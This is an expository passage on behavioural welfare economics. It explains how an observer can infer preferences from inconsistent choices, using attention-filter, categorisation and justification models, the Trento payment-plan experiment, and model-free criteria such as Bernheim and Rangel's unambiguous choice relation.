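Suppose she overlooks some funds, and removing a fund she overlooked doesn't change which others she notices. When the employer withdraws y from the full menu, she switches from x to z. She must therefore have noticed y and preferred x to it. When the employer withdraws z instead, she switches from x to y, so she also prefers x to z. Fund x is her favourite, but her choices don't show whether she prefers y or z.

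Masatlioglu and colleagues suggest how this pattern might come about. Funds y and z are easy to find, and x is in the small print. If she sees both y and z, she can't easily decide between them, so she reads the whole list and finds x. If she sees only one of them, she takes it and reads no further.

Now suppose she categorises the funds and has a transitive preference. She never drops anything from a menu of two, so her pairwise choices reveal her preference, which ranks y first, z second and x last. To explain why she picks x from the full menu, the observer needs one comparison between categories, with {x} above {y, z}. Perhaps y and z hold shares and x holds bonds. She dismisses both share funds as "the risky ones" when she sees them together, but judges either one on its merits when it is offered without the other.

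If she needs a justification, x again comes last. She picks x from the full menu, so she can justify it there, and she can still justify it when there are fewer funds. Yet she picks y or z when either is the only alternative to x, so she prefers both to x. Two rationales, growth and safety, are enough to produce her choices. Growth puts y and z above x but doesn't rank one over the other. Safety ranks x first, then y, then z. When all three funds are on offer, growth can't justify a single choice, so x is the only fund she can justify. Between y and z she can justify only y, so that choice doesn't show which she prefers.

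| Assumed process | Does it fit? | What the observer infers |
|---|---|---|
| A single ordering | No | – |
| Rational shortlist method | No | – |
| Attention filter | Yes | x is better than y and z |
| Categories, transitive preference | Yes | y is best, then z, then x |
| Need for a justification, transitive preference | Yes | y and z are better than x |
| Attention filter and crowded shelf together | No | – |

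The last row fails because the crowded-shelf condition leads to the same comparisons as the need for a justification, and those comparisons contradict the attention filter. Assuming both restrictions gave the observer the most information in the earlier examples, but here it leaves no candidate.

Satisficing could also lead her to choose x. Suppose she looks at y first, then z, then x, and is less demanding when there are only two funds, as the students in the experiment by Caplin and colleagues were with shorter menus. She then takes the first fund she sees from any pair, but keeps looking until she reaches x when there are three. In that case x is the best fund, because only x meets her higher standard.

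If an observer allows for attention filters, categories and justifications, and pools the preference orderings possible under each, four remain: x-y-z, x-z-y, y-z-x and z-y-x. No pair of funds is ranked the same way in all four. The employee has already chosen from every menu that three funds can form, so more choices of the same kind won't show which ordering is correct.

### Different processes, same choices

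With more funds to choose from, choices could at least distinguish attention filters from categories and justifications. An attention filter can explain choices that violate Weak WARP, like those of the shopper who sees a second decoy, but categories and justifications can't. Categories can explain the earlier example that an attention filter can't, because the filter would require a to be ranked both above and below b.

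Choices cannot distinguish the categories model from the justifications model in their general forms, where the preference may contain cycles. However many options there are, both models fit a person's choices from all menus exactly when those choices satisfy Weak WARP.

An observer could redescribe a categoriser as someone who needs justifications. The construction works for any choices that satisfy Weak WARP. It treats the pairwise choices as the person's preference and gives her one rationale for each menu, which ranks her pick above everything else on that menu and makes no other comparison. She can then justify whatever she picks. The only other options she can justify on a menu are those she picks from larger menus that contain it. Suppose she picks x from a menu and can also justify w there, because she picks w from a larger one. She must pick x over w from the pair, because otherwise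 she would pick w from the pair and from the larger menu but not from the menu in between, which Weak WARP forbids. So she prefers x to w, and the justification model correctly predicts that she picks x.

De Clippel and Rozen (2021) point out in *Bounded rationality and limited data sets* that what we can test about a theory depends only on the set of choice functions it allows, not on the mental process it describes.

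The two models do differ when the preference has to be transitive. Manzini and Mariotti prove that any choices that fit transitive categorising also fit justification with a transitive preference, but not the other way round. For example, the driver's pairwise cycle rules out transitive categorising, but the need for a justification can explain it if route C is better than route A. Since choices can never rule out justification without also ruling out transitive categorising, someone who believes that people categorise will need evidence other than choices to support this.

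If the transitive versions of both models fit a person's choices, their welfare rankings never contradict each other. Whenever a switch between menus shows under justification that x is better than y, Weak WARP implies that the person also picks x from the pair, so an observer who assumes categorisation agrees. An observer who can't decide between the two models can therefore safely use the comparisons that justification gives. In the pension example, these rank y and z above x, and only the order of y and z remains in doubt. An attention filter, by contrast, reverses both comparisons.

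Manzini and Mariotti suggest choosing between the two interpretations by context. Categorising is more plausible when the options are complicated, and justification when people have conflicting motives, such as wanting both to keep their money and to feel generous. This is sensible, but a choice of pension fund could easily involve both.

### Consistent choices can mislead too

If the employee had also picked y from the full menu, her choices would have satisfied WARP, and the standard inference would rank y above z and z above x. But she might still have overlooked x every time. Masatlioglu and colleagues point out that choices satisfying WARP can come entirely from inattention, since the person may have considered only what she chose. WARP only restricts what people choose, so inferring their preferences also requires an assumption about how they choose.

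An observer who saw only her pairwise choices would have been in the same position. Those choices fit the ordering y-z-x perfectly, so the observer would have had no evidence that she chooses x when all three funds are available.

People can also notice every option and still choose consistently against their own interests. Dalton and Ghosal (2011), in *Behavioral Decisions and Welfare*, give the example of someone deciding whether to drink. Alcohol adds 1 to her utility, but being drunk takes away 2, so drinking leaves her at −1 and abstaining at 0. But she treats her state of mind as fixed when she decides. Drunk or sober, a drink looks 1 better than no drink, so she always drinks. Her choices satisfy WARP, and an observer who trusted them would conclude that drinking is better for her. The paper also gives conditions under which choices alone would reveal such a mistake, but the observer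 has to see the person choose in two different situations.

### The Trento experiment

Manzini and Mariotti used their experiment with payment plans to find out which models describe real choices best. They ran it with students at the University of Trento in Italy and reported it in their 2008 working paper. Each student chose among plans that paid €48 in instalments over nine months. The payments could rise, fall, stay the same or include one large payment at the end. Four plans had two instalments and four had three. Students answered 22 questions, which covered every possible menu of two or more plans from each set of four.

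For 102 students, the experimenters drew one question at random and paid out the plan the student had picked. The other 56 made hypothetical choices and received only a €5 fee. The experimenters suspected that people would be more consistent when nothing was at stake, because people like to think they do what they say they would do.

A student counts as violating a condition if either of the two sets of choices violates it:

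| Violation | Paid students | Unpaid students |
|---|---|---|
| WARP | 52.9% | 39.3% |
| Menu effect | 50.0% | 39.3% |
| Pairwise cycle | 16.7% | 7.1% |
| Weak WARP | 28.4% | 14.3% |

Menu effects were far more common than cycles, and most students with a cycle also had a menu effect. Only three paid students violated WARP through cycles alone, and no unpaid student did. The rational shortlist method can explain cycles but not menu effects, so it accounts for only those three students and the ones who satisfied WARP. Other experiments have found many more cycles. Manzini and Mariotti think this is because those experiments offered options that differed only slightly from their neighbours, such as gambles with nearly equal prizes, which encourages people to compare first on one feature and then on another.

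### Selten's score

Weak WARP fits more students than WARP, but it also allows much more behaviour. Manzini and Mariotti therefore use a measure devised by the economist Reinhard Selten:

score = share of people who fit the model − share of possible behaviour that the model allows.

A model that allows every possible pattern of choices fits everyone but scores zero. Each student in Trento made two complete sets of choices, so the share of behaviour that a model allows is the square of its share for one set. There are 20,736 possible choice functions for four plans, and the single-ordering model allows 24 of them. The square of 24/20,736 is about 1 in 750,000, so this model's score is practically the same as the share of students who fit it.

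The working paper miscounts the choice functions that satisfy Weak WARP. It groups them by how many of the other plans the person's pick from the full menu beats in pairwise choices, and the error is in the group where the pick beats exactly one. Suppose the pick, w, beats a but loses to u and v. Under Weak WARP, the person then can't choose a from either of the three-plan menus that contain both w and a. That leaves two possible choices from each of those menus and three from each of the other two three-plan menus, or 36 combinations. With four possible picks, three plans that the pick could beat and eight patterns for the remaining pairs, the group has 4 × 3 × 36 × 8 = 3,456 choice functions. The paper gives this formula but reports the result as 5,184.

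The other cases contribute 96, 1,152 and 2,592, so the correct total is 7,296 instead of 9,024. The share of behaviour allowed across both sets of plans falls from 0.189 to 0.124.

A separate count confirms this. Giarlotta, Petralia and Watson (2022), in *Bounded rationality is rare*, treat two choice functions as the same pattern if they differ only in the names of the options. There are 24 ways to rearrange the names of four options, so the 20,736 choice functions reduce to 864 patterns. Of these, 304 satisfy Weak WARP, which corresponds to 304 × 24 = 7,296 choice functions.

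The paper also understates how many of these choice functions a transitive preference rules out under justification. The number is 120 rather than 72, which makes little difference. With both corrections, the results are:

| Model | Behaviour allowed | Fit, paid | Score, paid | Fit, unpaid | Score, unpaid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A single ordering | 0.000 | 47.1% | 0.471 | 60.7% | 0.607 |
| Rational shortlist method | 0.000 | 50.0% | 0.500 | 60.7% | 0.607 |
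| Categories or justification, general form | 0.124 | 71.6% | 0.592 | 85.7% | 0.733 |
| Justification, transitive preference | 0.120 | 71.6% | 0.596 | 85.7% | 0.737 |
| Categories, transitive preference | 0.023 | 65.7% | 0.634 | 82.1% | 0.798 |

As in the working paper, transitive categorising comes first, but its lead over the general form among paid students shrinks from 0.107 to 0.042. If five more of these students had produced a cycle while still satisfying Weak WARP, the general form would have come first. The abstract of Manzini and Mariotti's 2012 article describes the categorising model and its use for judging welfare, but doesn't mention an experiment.

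### A good fit is not enough

Selten's score compares each model with random choice. The Trento students clearly weren't choosing at random, since almost half of them gave the same answers, preferring to get their money early. A more plausible alternative to these models is that each student has a single preference ordering and occasionally makes mistakes.

Suppose a student ranks four plans in the order a, b, c, d and picks the best from every menu except one. If she slips on the menu {c, d}, her choices still satisfy WARP because they fit the order a, b, d, c. A slip on any of the other ten menus violates WARP. Of those ten cases, eight produce a menu effect and seven still satisfy Weak WARP. Occasional slips would therefore also produce mostly menu effects, and the choices would usually still satisfy Weak WARP.

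In Trento, 25 of the 54 paid students who violated WARP satisfied Weak WARP, as did 14 of the 22 unpaid ones. These shares, 46 and 64 percent, are no higher than the 70 percent we would expect from single slips. The students had to confirm each choice, which should have prevented most stray clicks, but people can also be undecided or change their minds over 22 questions. The experiment is good evidence against shortlisting as a general account of inconsistent choice, but much weaker evidence that the students were categorising.

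The difference matters for welfare. Suppose the student's one mistake is to choose b when offered only a and b, and she chooses a from all three larger menus that contain both. An observer who assumes transitive categorising would rank b first because of that mistake.

Decision processes can be hard to tell apart even with larger data sets. In *Semi-Parametric Approach to Behavioral Biases*, Seror (2024) assumes that a bias distorts people's choices and looks for the strength of distortion whose removal makes the choices most consistent. In an investment experiment and a set of supermarket purchases, either inattention or salience (being drawn to whatever stands out) accounts for more than 99 percent of the inconsistency, though salience fits most people better.

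The correction also changes conclusions about preferences. In the uncorrected investment data, women and older people look more averse to risk. After the correction, risk aversion is lower in general and much less related to sex and age. Seror argues that these groups avoided risk partly because of the bias. That may be right, but the method selects the distortion because it makes people look consistent. Seror checks that random choices would violate consistency about as often in the corrected data as in the original. A more informative test would be to fit a distortion to random choices too and measure how much of their inconsistency it removes.

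Armstrong and Mindermann prove in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017) that choosing the simplest explanation of a person's behaviour doesn't single out one pair of goals and decision process. Some absurd pairs fit the behaviour perfectly and are about as simple as any reasonable one. For example, one pair assumes that the person's goal is to do whatever they do, and that they pursue it flawlessly.

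### When the observer sees only some menus

In principle, choices from a larger set of options test a model much more strictly. Giarlotta and colleagues prove this for thirteen models, including a single ordering, the rational shortlist method, and categories and justification in their general forms. For each model, the share of choice functions it can explain falls towards zero as the number of options grows. This is because choices that fit one of these models also fit it within any smaller group of the options. For example, 16 options can form 20 groups of four, with no two groups sharing more than one option. The choices within each group must pass separately, and about 35 percent of choice functions on four options satisfy Weak WARP. The share that passes in all 20 groups is therefore at most 0.35 to the power of 20, which is less than one in a billion.

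But nobody will choose from all 65,519 menus that 16 options can form, and even ten options form 1,013. In practice the observer has choices from a few menus that somebody else picked, and de Clippel and Rozen explain how this can lead to false conclusions. Observed choices are consistent with a model only if they can be extended to the remaining menus in a way the model allows. Earlier tests, including Manzini and Mariotti's for shortlisting and categorising, checked only whether the model could describe choices from the menus the observer had seen.

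De Clippel and Rozen give an example with five options and six menus:

| Menu | Choice |
|---|---|
| a, e | e |
| e, f | f |
| a, b, d | d |
| a, d, e | a |
| b, d, e | b |
| b, e, f | e |

On their own, these choices seem to fit an attention filter, because we can find a single ordering, and a consideration set for each menu, that don't conflict anywhere. The next question is what the person would choose from only b and d.

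She switches from a to e when d leaves the menu of a, d and e, so she prefers a to d. Yet she takes d from a, b and d, so she must have overlooked a there. Removing a would then change nothing, and she would take d from b and d. Similarly, she switches from e to f when b leaves the menu of b, e and f, so she prefers e to b. Yet she takes b from b, d and e, so she must have overlooked e there, and removing it would leave her taking b from b and d. She can't take both b and d, so either choice from this unobserved menu would refute the attention filter.

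Missing menus also limit what the observer can infer. If someone picks a from a, b, d and e, but b from a and b, the attention filter implies only that a is better than d or better than e. The observer could have found out which by seeing choices from the menus in between.

Such either-or conclusions make testing difficult. For attention filters and shortlisting, de Clippel and Rozen prove that testing is NP-hard in general, so a fast method that works for every data set is unlikely to exist. The crowded-shelf model is as easy to test as a single ordering, whichever menus the observer has.

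Their results also help decide which questions to ask. An attention filter is easy to test if, whenever the choices from two menus violate WARP, the observer also has the choice from the options the menus share. In the example, the person chooses d from {a, b, d} but b from {b, d, e}. The shared options are b and d, and {b, d} is the menu that exposes the contradiction. For shortlisting, the observer needs the choices from every pair and from every triple whose pairwise choices form a cycle.

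### Evidence beyond a single round of choices

Since the employee has already chosen from every menu of three funds, her employer needs evidence of another kind.

The most direct evidence concerns what she noticed. An attention filter can explain her choices only if she noticed all three funds on the full menu and overlooked x in both pairs. Eye-tracking could rule this out by showing that she studied x carefully before taking y. A brief glance wouldn't be enough, since people can look at something without considering it. A cheaper method is to tell her that x is available and ask her to choose between x and y again. She should now take x if she had overlooked it, but still take y if she was categorising or needed a justification. The employer would have to mention x without seeming to recommend it.

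Response times may help if some choices are habitual. Francesco Cerigioni's *Dual Decision Processes* (2021) models someone who repeats an old choice when a new situation is similar enough to a past one, and otherwise picks what she prefers. Only her deliberate choices then reveal her preference. If habitual choices are quicker, an observer could use speed to help identify them. If the employee chose quickly from pairs and slowly from the full menu, that would suggest that she searches properly only when the decision is hard, and so that she prefers x. But a longer menu also takes longer to read, and grouping the funds into categories might take time too.

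Another possibility is to let people try the options. *A Simple Experienced Choice Model* (2026) assumes that people make mistakes because of cognitive limits, but that these mistakes disappear once they have experienced the options. Under that assumption, the observer should give most weight to choices between options the person has already experienced. If the employee had held both x and y for some years, her next choice between them would show which was better for her. This would work well for lunches or bus routes, but less well for pensions, where the results may take decades to appear and depend heavily on luck.

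Someone who is still finding out what she likes may violate WARP without making any mistake in her reasoning. Ferreira and Gravel, in *Revealing preference discovery*, therefore track the order in which a person makes her choices. They derive separate tests for people who consider only the present menu and for people who also consider future menus, for instance by trying something now to see whether it will be worth choosing later.

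Finally, the observer can show people their inconsistent choices and give them a chance to revise. In *When Choices Are Mistakes* (2022), Kirby Nielsen and John Rehbeck asked subjects which rules of consistent choice they wanted their decisions to follow, and then had them choose among lotteries. Subjects whose choices broke a rule they had endorsed could change the choices, give up the rule or leave the conflict as it was. Many subjects wanted to follow the rules and changed their choices to fit them. This suggests that they regarded at least some of their violations as mistakes, which choices alone could not have shown.

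How people revise their choices can be informative about the process behind them. Shown all four of her choices, the employee might say that she hadn't realised x was available in the pairs, and switch to it. Or she might decide that she had dismissed the share funds too quickly, and take y from the full menu. But her employer should be careful about inferring a preference from the revision. Putting y first takes one change and putting x first takes two, so if she only wants to look consistent with as little effort as possible, she will put y first.

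## Welfare criteria that assume no decision process

The employer with three pension funds could look only at what the employee chose, without working out how she decides. She picked x when offered all three funds, but when offered pairs she picked y over x, z over x and y over z. She never picked z when y was available, which suggests that y is better for her than z, however she made her choices. Criteria that rank alternatives this way, without assuming a decision process, are called model-free.

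### The unambiguous choice relation

*Beyond Revealed Preference* (Bernheim and Rangel, 2008) proposes the best-known model-free criterion. A person unambiguously chooses x over y, written x P* y, if she never picks y when x is available, regardless of the other options or the frame. The observer then treats x as better for her than y.

This gives the same ordering as standard revealed preference if her choices satisfy WARP, and it may still rank some pairs if they don't. The pension employee unambiguously chose y over z, but she picked x once when y was available and y once when x was, so the observer can't rank those two. The same is true of x and z. The employer can therefore drop z but can't decide between x and y. This ranks only one pair, but pooling the three models that fitted her choices ranked none.

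The relation "unambiguously chosen over" need not be transitive. The driver took route A when all three routes were open. When only two were open, the driver took A over B, B over C, and C over A. A is unambiguously chosen over B, and B over C, but A is not unambiguously chosen over C, because the driver took C when B was closed.

P* can't contain a cycle, though. Suppose x₁ P* x₂, x₂ P* x₃ and so on back to x₁. The person has to pick something from the menu that contains only these alternatives, but whatever she picks is something she supposedly never chooses when another alternative on that menu is available. This argument relies on a choice from that menu, so Bernheim and Rangel assume that the observer knows what the person would choose from every finite menu. An observer who saw only the driver's choices from pairs would find a cycle and couldn't call any route best.

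Bernheim and Rangel's main argument for P* is that it never implies a choice was a mistake. If someone picks x from a menu, nothing else on that menu can be unambiguously better, since that would mean she never picks x when the other option is available. They also prove that no other criterion with this property ranks more pairs. If another criterion ranks x above y but P* doesn't, then the person picked y at least once when x was available, and that criterion implies she should have picked x.

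An option can count as best on a menu even if the person doesn't pick it. Bernheim and Rangel imagine a shopper who buys strawberry jam whenever there is only one other flavour, but buys nothing when there are thirty. They leave open whether buying nothing is best for him, because he chose it from the full range, or strawberry jam is best and thirty flavours were too many to deal with. An observer who assumed that he categorises would favour the jam.

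### More observations, fewer rankings

Rubinstein and Salant object that the observer can end up with very few rankings. A new choice from a menu the observer has already seen can remove a comparison but can't add one. Ferreira, in *Which choices merit deference*, makes the same point.

Take the person who ranked four holiday destinations, and suppose the observer treats each ranking as a full set of choices. The small-errors model, in which only neighbours can swap, makes a useful comparison:

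| Rankings seen so far | Pairs ranked by unambiguous choice | Pairs ranked under small errors |
|---|---|---|
| a-b-c-d | 6 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| a-b-c-d, b-a-d-c | 4 of 6 | 4 of 6 |
| a-b-c-d, b-a-d-c, a-c-b-d | 3 of 6 | 6 of 6 |

The inconsistencies that help an observer who knows how the person makes mistakes leave Bernheim and Rangel's observer with less evidence about the person's welfare.

How often each ranking occurs makes no difference. If a voter answers Left-Centre-Right in 99 surveys and Centre-Right-Left in one, that one answer removes two of the three comparisons, leaving only Centre above Right.

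Bernheim and Rangel accept this ambiguity as a consequence of respecting choice. They also prove that if each choice is close in value to what a consistent person would choose, their conclusions are close to the standard ones. This result applies only when every mistake is small, and one badly wrong choice in a hundred can still leave two options unranked.

Partial conclusions can be enough for some decisions. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2016), Bernheim gives the example of someone who will accept anything from $3 to $5 for an object, depending on the frame. The observer concludes that the object is worth between $3 and $5 to her. It would therefore be worth providing at a cost of $2 but not at $6, while at $4 the range would not settle the decision.

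### Discarding suspect choices

Bernheim and Rangel's remedy is to ignore some of the choices. With fewer choices there are fewer conflicts, so more pairs may become comparable.

They propose discarding a choice if the person misunderstood what she was choosing from. She may have overlooked some options, forgotten relevant facts or wrongly predicted the consequences. Their example is American visitors to Britain who look left before stepping into the road, although the traffic comes from the right. Stepping out doesn't show that these visitors want to be hit, so the observer should look instead at what they do when they have noticed the traffic. Evidence of a misunderstanding could come from a brain scan, a simple test of what the person knew, or the person's own admission.

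They are wary of other grounds for discarding choices. A rule that follows the person's most frequent choice depends on how finely the observer divides up the frames, and it may discard a choice made in an unusual frame that helped her decide well. Asking her to choose between her own conflicting choices only adds another choice, which may conflict with the rest.

Discarding choices does rely on some theory of how people decide. For example, some shoppers buy more when the shop adds sales tax at the till than when the price tag includes it. *Price-Based Attention and Welfare* (2025) notes that research in Bernheim and Rangel's tradition handles this by assuming that consumers maximise utility when the price includes the tax. This is a modest assumption about attention, because the economist needs to know when shoppers overlook the tax but not how they choose what to look at.

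A stronger assumption about which choices to discard can give the same ranking as a model of the decision process. Bernheim and Rangel consider keeping only choices from pairs, on the grounds that people handle simple decisions better. For the pension employee this gives the ranking y-z-x, as does Manzini and Mariotti's transitive categorising. Bernheim and Rangel point out that choices from pairs may form a cycle, as the driver's do. In *Behavioral Welfare Economics*, Bernheim (2008) expects that evidence good enough to support a model of the process would usually also justify discarding choices in a way that leads to the same ranking.

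Discarding choices can remove the evidence that someone prefers x to y, but it can't turn it into evidence that she prefers y. If she never picks y when x is available, that remains true of whichever choices the observer keeps. An observer with a model of how she decides can interpret the same choices as evidence that she prefers y.

It also isn't obvious who should decide which choices are suspect. In an experiment that Ferreira describes, people chose a snack a week in advance, then got an unexpected chance to choose again when the time came. Of those who had picked a healthy snack, between 62 and 82 percent switched to an unhealthy one, depending on how hungry they were on each occasion. One could discard the second choice as impulsive, or the first as wishful. Ferreira suggests asking people which choices they would want to repeat, and counting only those. This leaves the decision to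 the chooser, but Ferreira concedes that people's answers can also depend on how the question is asked.

### When the two approaches contradict each other

So far the observer with a model has reached conclusions where Bernheim and Rangel's observer reached none. The two can also reach opposite conclusions.

Rubinstein and Salant give an example in which someone ranks four alternatives c-b-a-d on one occasion and d-b-a-c on another. Since b is above a both times, b is unambiguously chosen over a. But suppose that large mistakes are accompanied by smaller ones, so that if x is really better than y and y is really better than z, a person who ranks z above x also ranks z above y and y above x.

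The two reports disagree about c and d, so one of them must have that pair the wrong way round. Suppose c is really better than d, which makes the second report, d-b-a-c, the mistaken one. We can then work out where a belongs:

- If a were better than c, putting d above a would be a large mistake, and the person would also have put c above a. The report has a above c.
- If a were worse than d, putting a above c would be a large mistake, and the person would also have put a above d. The report has d above a.

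So a lies between c and d, and by the same argument so does b. If b were better than a, putting a above c would be a large mistake, and it would also have put a above b. But the report has b above a, so the true ranking must be c-a-b-d. If d is really better than c, the same reasoning applied to the first report gives d-a-b-c. Either way, a is better than b, although the person put b first every time.

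Someone who sometimes confuses similar options and sometimes misreads the scale could easily produce both reports, since under each candidate one report swaps two neighbours and the other is exactly upside down. But the observer has to believe that the person got a and b wrong on both occasions, for different reasons. The person may instead have changed their mind about c and d. A satisficer with perfect recall could also have produced both reports. If the options came in the order c, b, a, d, and all were good enough on the first occasion but only d was on the second, the true ranking would be d-b-a-c, with b above a. The example shows that a unanimous choice can be a mistake, but an observer should want separate evidence that the person misread the scale before acting on that possibility.

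Masatlioglu and colleagues' example is more realistic. A customer visits only the first aisle of a supermarket. The aisle has room for two products, but x and y come in boxes too big to fit there together. The shop fills the aisle in the order y, z, x, t, skipping anything that doesn't fit, so she never sees x if y is in stock. Her true ranking, from best to worst, is t, x, z, y.

| In stock | In the first aisle | Choice |
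|---|---|---|
| x, y, z, t | y, z | z |
| x, y, z | y, z | z |
| x, y, t | y, t | t |
| x, z, t | x, z | x |
| y, z, t | y, z | z |
| x, y | y | y |
| Any other pair | both | whichever she prefers |

A shopper never picks x when y is in stock, and she picks y when the shop has only those two, so y is unambiguously chosen over x. But an observer who assumes an attention filter infers that if her choice changes when an item she didn't pick sells out, she had noticed that item and preferred the one she picked. With x, z and t in stock she picks x, and when z sells out she switches to t, so x is better than z. With x, y and z in stock she picks z, and when y sells out she switches to x, so z is better than y, and therefore x is better than y.

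The conflict also arises for more general models of attention, as *Revealed Preference Analysis Under Limited Attention* (2022) acknowledges about its own.

The process is plausible, since shops run out of space and customers skip aisles, but it is doubtful whether an observer who knew nothing about the aisles should infer it. The customer's choices among x, y and z form a pairwise cycle, which several other processes could explain. For example, if crowded shelves limited her instead, the same choices would not show whether x or y was better.

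If the observer knows about the aisles, the two approaches no longer disagree. Bernheim and Rangel would discard every choice she made while x was out of sight. That leaves no choice between x and y, but the shop could replace z in the first aisle with x in a smaller box and see whether she takes x or y. Knowing about the misread scale wouldn't reconcile the two approaches in the same way, because neither report puts a above b.

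### The case for modelling the process

Manzini and Mariotti defend modelling the decision process in their 2014 article. A policymaker who sees inconsistent choices can't follow all of them and so needs a "way to disrespect choice", as they put it (quoted in Ferreira), which a model of the process provides. For instance, if the employee categorises, the policymaker should disregard her choice from the full menu.

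Choices can also show that a model is wrong. Choices that violate Weak WARP rule out categorising and any conclusion about welfare based on it. No choices can refute the unambiguous choice relation. Manzini and Mariotti prioritise choices as evidence, but they would also use physiological measurements, surveys and what people say about their decisions.

As Grüne-Yanoff and colleagues report, Manzini and Mariotti concede three problems:

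1. Different models may fit the same choices, as they did for the pension employee.
2. The parts of a single model may have more than one interpretation, like the driver's two criteria.
3. Even if the interpretation is settled, different versions of those parts may explain the choices, as in the arbitrator's case.

For the first two problems, Manzini and Mariotti suggest using evidence other than choices. When models fit equally well, they also suggest preferring the more economical one, for example by Selten's score. Grüne-Yanoff and colleagues point out that this treats economy as a sign that a model predicts well, not that it is true. That may be enough for forecasting, but it isn't enough for judging welfare, since two models can predict the same choices and rank the options in opposite ways.

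The third problem is still open. *Distilling Models of Bounded-Rational Choice* (2026) notes that for several well-known models, including limited attention, more than one version usually fits, even when the observer has seen choices from every menu. It addresses which version to use for welfare analysis when there is no other evidence.

### Bernheim's objections

Bernheim thinks these problems rule out the method as a general approach. Economists will always be able to invent several explanations for the same choices, and testing can't decide between explanations that make the same predictions. His main example is impatience. Suppose someone prefers 60 units of enjoyment today to 100 tomorrow, but prefers 100 in 31 days to 60 in 30 days. In a standard model, she halves the value of any enjoyment that isn't immediate, so she compares 60 with 50 in the first choice and 30 with 50 in the second.

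Bernheim lists six interpretations of this model. In one, she really cares about every day equally, but an irrational attraction to the present distorts her decision today. Waiting is then better for her in both cases. In another, each day's delay halves the value of a reward to her, but anxiety about the distant future makes her give it too much weight. Taking the 60 is then better in both cases, and her mistake is the plan to wait next month. Both interpretations fit the same choices and pass the same tests.

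Bernheim doubts that evidence from psychology or neuroscience can settle such disputes. A scan might show that immediate and delayed rewards activate different parts of the brain, but not which part is responsible for the mistake. Cherepanov and colleagues' rationales and Manzini and Mariotti's categories raise the same problem, because one could relabel either as the person's preference and draw different conclusions about welfare without changing how the model works.

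This objection seems right about motives but has less force when applied to inattention. If the supermarket customer takes x as soon as someone shows it to her, it would be perverse to insist that she had preferred to overlook it. Bernheim makes a similar exception by allowing evidence about mistakes in processing facts.

In 2016 Bernheim put the objection more mildly. He finds the appeal of modelling the process "undeniable" and its use compelling in some cases, but he objects that it forces economists to take strong stands on processes they only partly understand. Because the method recovers a single consistent preference, the economist has to explain away every inconsistency. Under Bernheim's alternative, the economist discards only clearly misinformed choices and applies the unambiguous choice relation to the rest, even where they conflict.

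He also argues that welfare analysis doesn't have to assume that true preferences exist. People may have no overall ranking, and may weigh up the different aspects of their lives only when they have to choose or answer a question. If the weights depend on the context, two conflicting choices can both be sincere judgements, with no further fact about which was the mistake. The observer should then respect both and accept that the comparison is inconclusive.

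If there is a true ranking, however, relying on unambiguous choice also requires the assumption that whenever x is really better than y, the person picks x at least once when y is available. Dalton and Ghosal's drinker, who always drinks although abstaining would leave him better off, violates this assumption, as does the supermarket customer. It is weaker than a full model of the decision process, but the choices can't confirm it either.

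### Other criteria without a process

Some economists have proposed criteria that rank more pairs of alternatives than Bernheim and Rangel's, but these criteria sometimes overrule a choice. Apesteguia and Ballester (2015), in *A Measure of Rationality and Welfare*, look for the ordering closest to a person's choices. For each choice, they count the available alternatives that an ordering places above the one the person picked. The ordering with the lowest total is the welfare ordering, and its total measures how inconsistent the person's choices are.

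For the driver, the closest ordering is A-B-C. It conflicts only with the choice of C over A, where it ranks one available route above the one the driver took, so its total is 1. Every other ordering has a total of at least 2. Unlike the unambiguous choice relation, this method gives a complete ranking and accounts for how often each choice occurs, so the voter with 99 identical answers keeps the ranking L-C-R.

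But the frequencies may be unrelated to welfare. Suppose roadworks close route B three times while each of the other situations occurs once. The driver takes C over A three times, so the total for A-B-C rises to 3, and C-A-B becomes the closest ordering with a total of 2. The roadworks have changed the ordering that is supposed to represent the driver's welfare.

The method works well if people are always more likely to choose better options than worse ones. It fails for the customer who prefers x but usually overlooks it. She buys y more often than x when both are available, so the ordering closest to her choices puts y first.

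Nishimura (2018), in *The Transitive Core*, starts from choices between pairs that may contain cycles. He ranks x above y only if x does at least as well as y against every other alternative, so that x beats whatever y beats, and whatever beats x also beats y. The resulting ranking is always transitive, but for the driver it ranks no route above another. A beats B, for instance, but isn't ranked above it because C beats A and loses to B. A fourth route that beat all three would be ranked above them, but the three would remain unranked against each other. This seems about right when cycles come from ignoring small differences, as with the house buyer, because a large enough difference still affects the ranking.

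Green and Hojman (2007), in *Choice, Rationality, and Welfare Measurement*, suppose that each person has many conflicting motives, which settle each decision by something like a vote. Green and Hojman judge one option better than another only if all the motives agree. Bernheim explains why this criterion leads to very weak conclusions. If someone always chooses x over y, most of her motives must favour x, but a minority might favour y, and those might matter more to how well her life goes. The observer can rule out that every motive favours y, but can't tell whether every motive favours x, even if her choices are perfectly consistent. The theory also fits every possible pattern of choices, so no behaviour could refute it.

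Strictly speaking, Green and Hojman do assume a process, but one so flexible that it hardly restricts anything.

### How precise are the criteria in practice?

Whether the unambiguous choice relation ranks enough pairs to be useful depends on how inconsistent people are. If someone chose at random from every menu, the relation would quickly become useless as the number of alternatives grew. With three alternatives, it would rank a given pair, x and y, with probability 2/3. With four, x and y appear together in one pair, two triples and the full menu. The probability that the person never picks y from any of these menus is 1/2 × 2/3 × 2/3 × 3/4 = 1/6, and the same is true of x, so the relation ranks the pair with probability 1/3. The probability falls to 10 percent with five alternatives and about 1 percent with six.

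Real choices are much more orderly than this. Bouacida and Martin (2021), in *Predictive Power in Behavioral Welfare Economics*, applied the unambiguous choice relation and Nishimura's transitive core to standard data sets from the laboratory and the field, and measured how far each criterion narrowed down what a person should have from each menu. For most individuals, the criteria left little ambiguity, even though their choices contained inconsistencies. An earlier version of the paper reports that the unambiguous choice relation gives tight predictions for most of the choice patterns people produced, but no clear guidance for most of the patterns they could have produced.

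Precision depended on the kind of inconsistency as well as the amount. It was closely related to the number of direct cycles, in which a person chooses x when y is available and y when x is available, and to the share of all cycles that were direct. This makes sense because a direct cycle is what stops the unambiguous choice relation from ranking a pair.

Manzini and Mariotti's experiment in Trento suggests why ordinary inconsistencies leave so few pairs unranked. Nearly half of the paid students never violated WARP, and for them the relation ranks every pair of plans within each set. If a student follows a single ranking of four plans except for one slip, the relation leaves at most three of the six pairs unranked. It leaves three unranked only if she picks her least favourite plan from the full menu.

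Bouacida and Martin's results considerably weaken the complaint that the criterion is too coarse to use, but they don't fully answer Rubinstein and Salant, who were concerned with what happens as observations of the same person accumulate across different frames. In Trento, each student chose from each menu only once, under the same conditions. If the experimenters had repeated the questions for a month, changing the order of the plans or the default, some of the comparisons would probably have disappeared.

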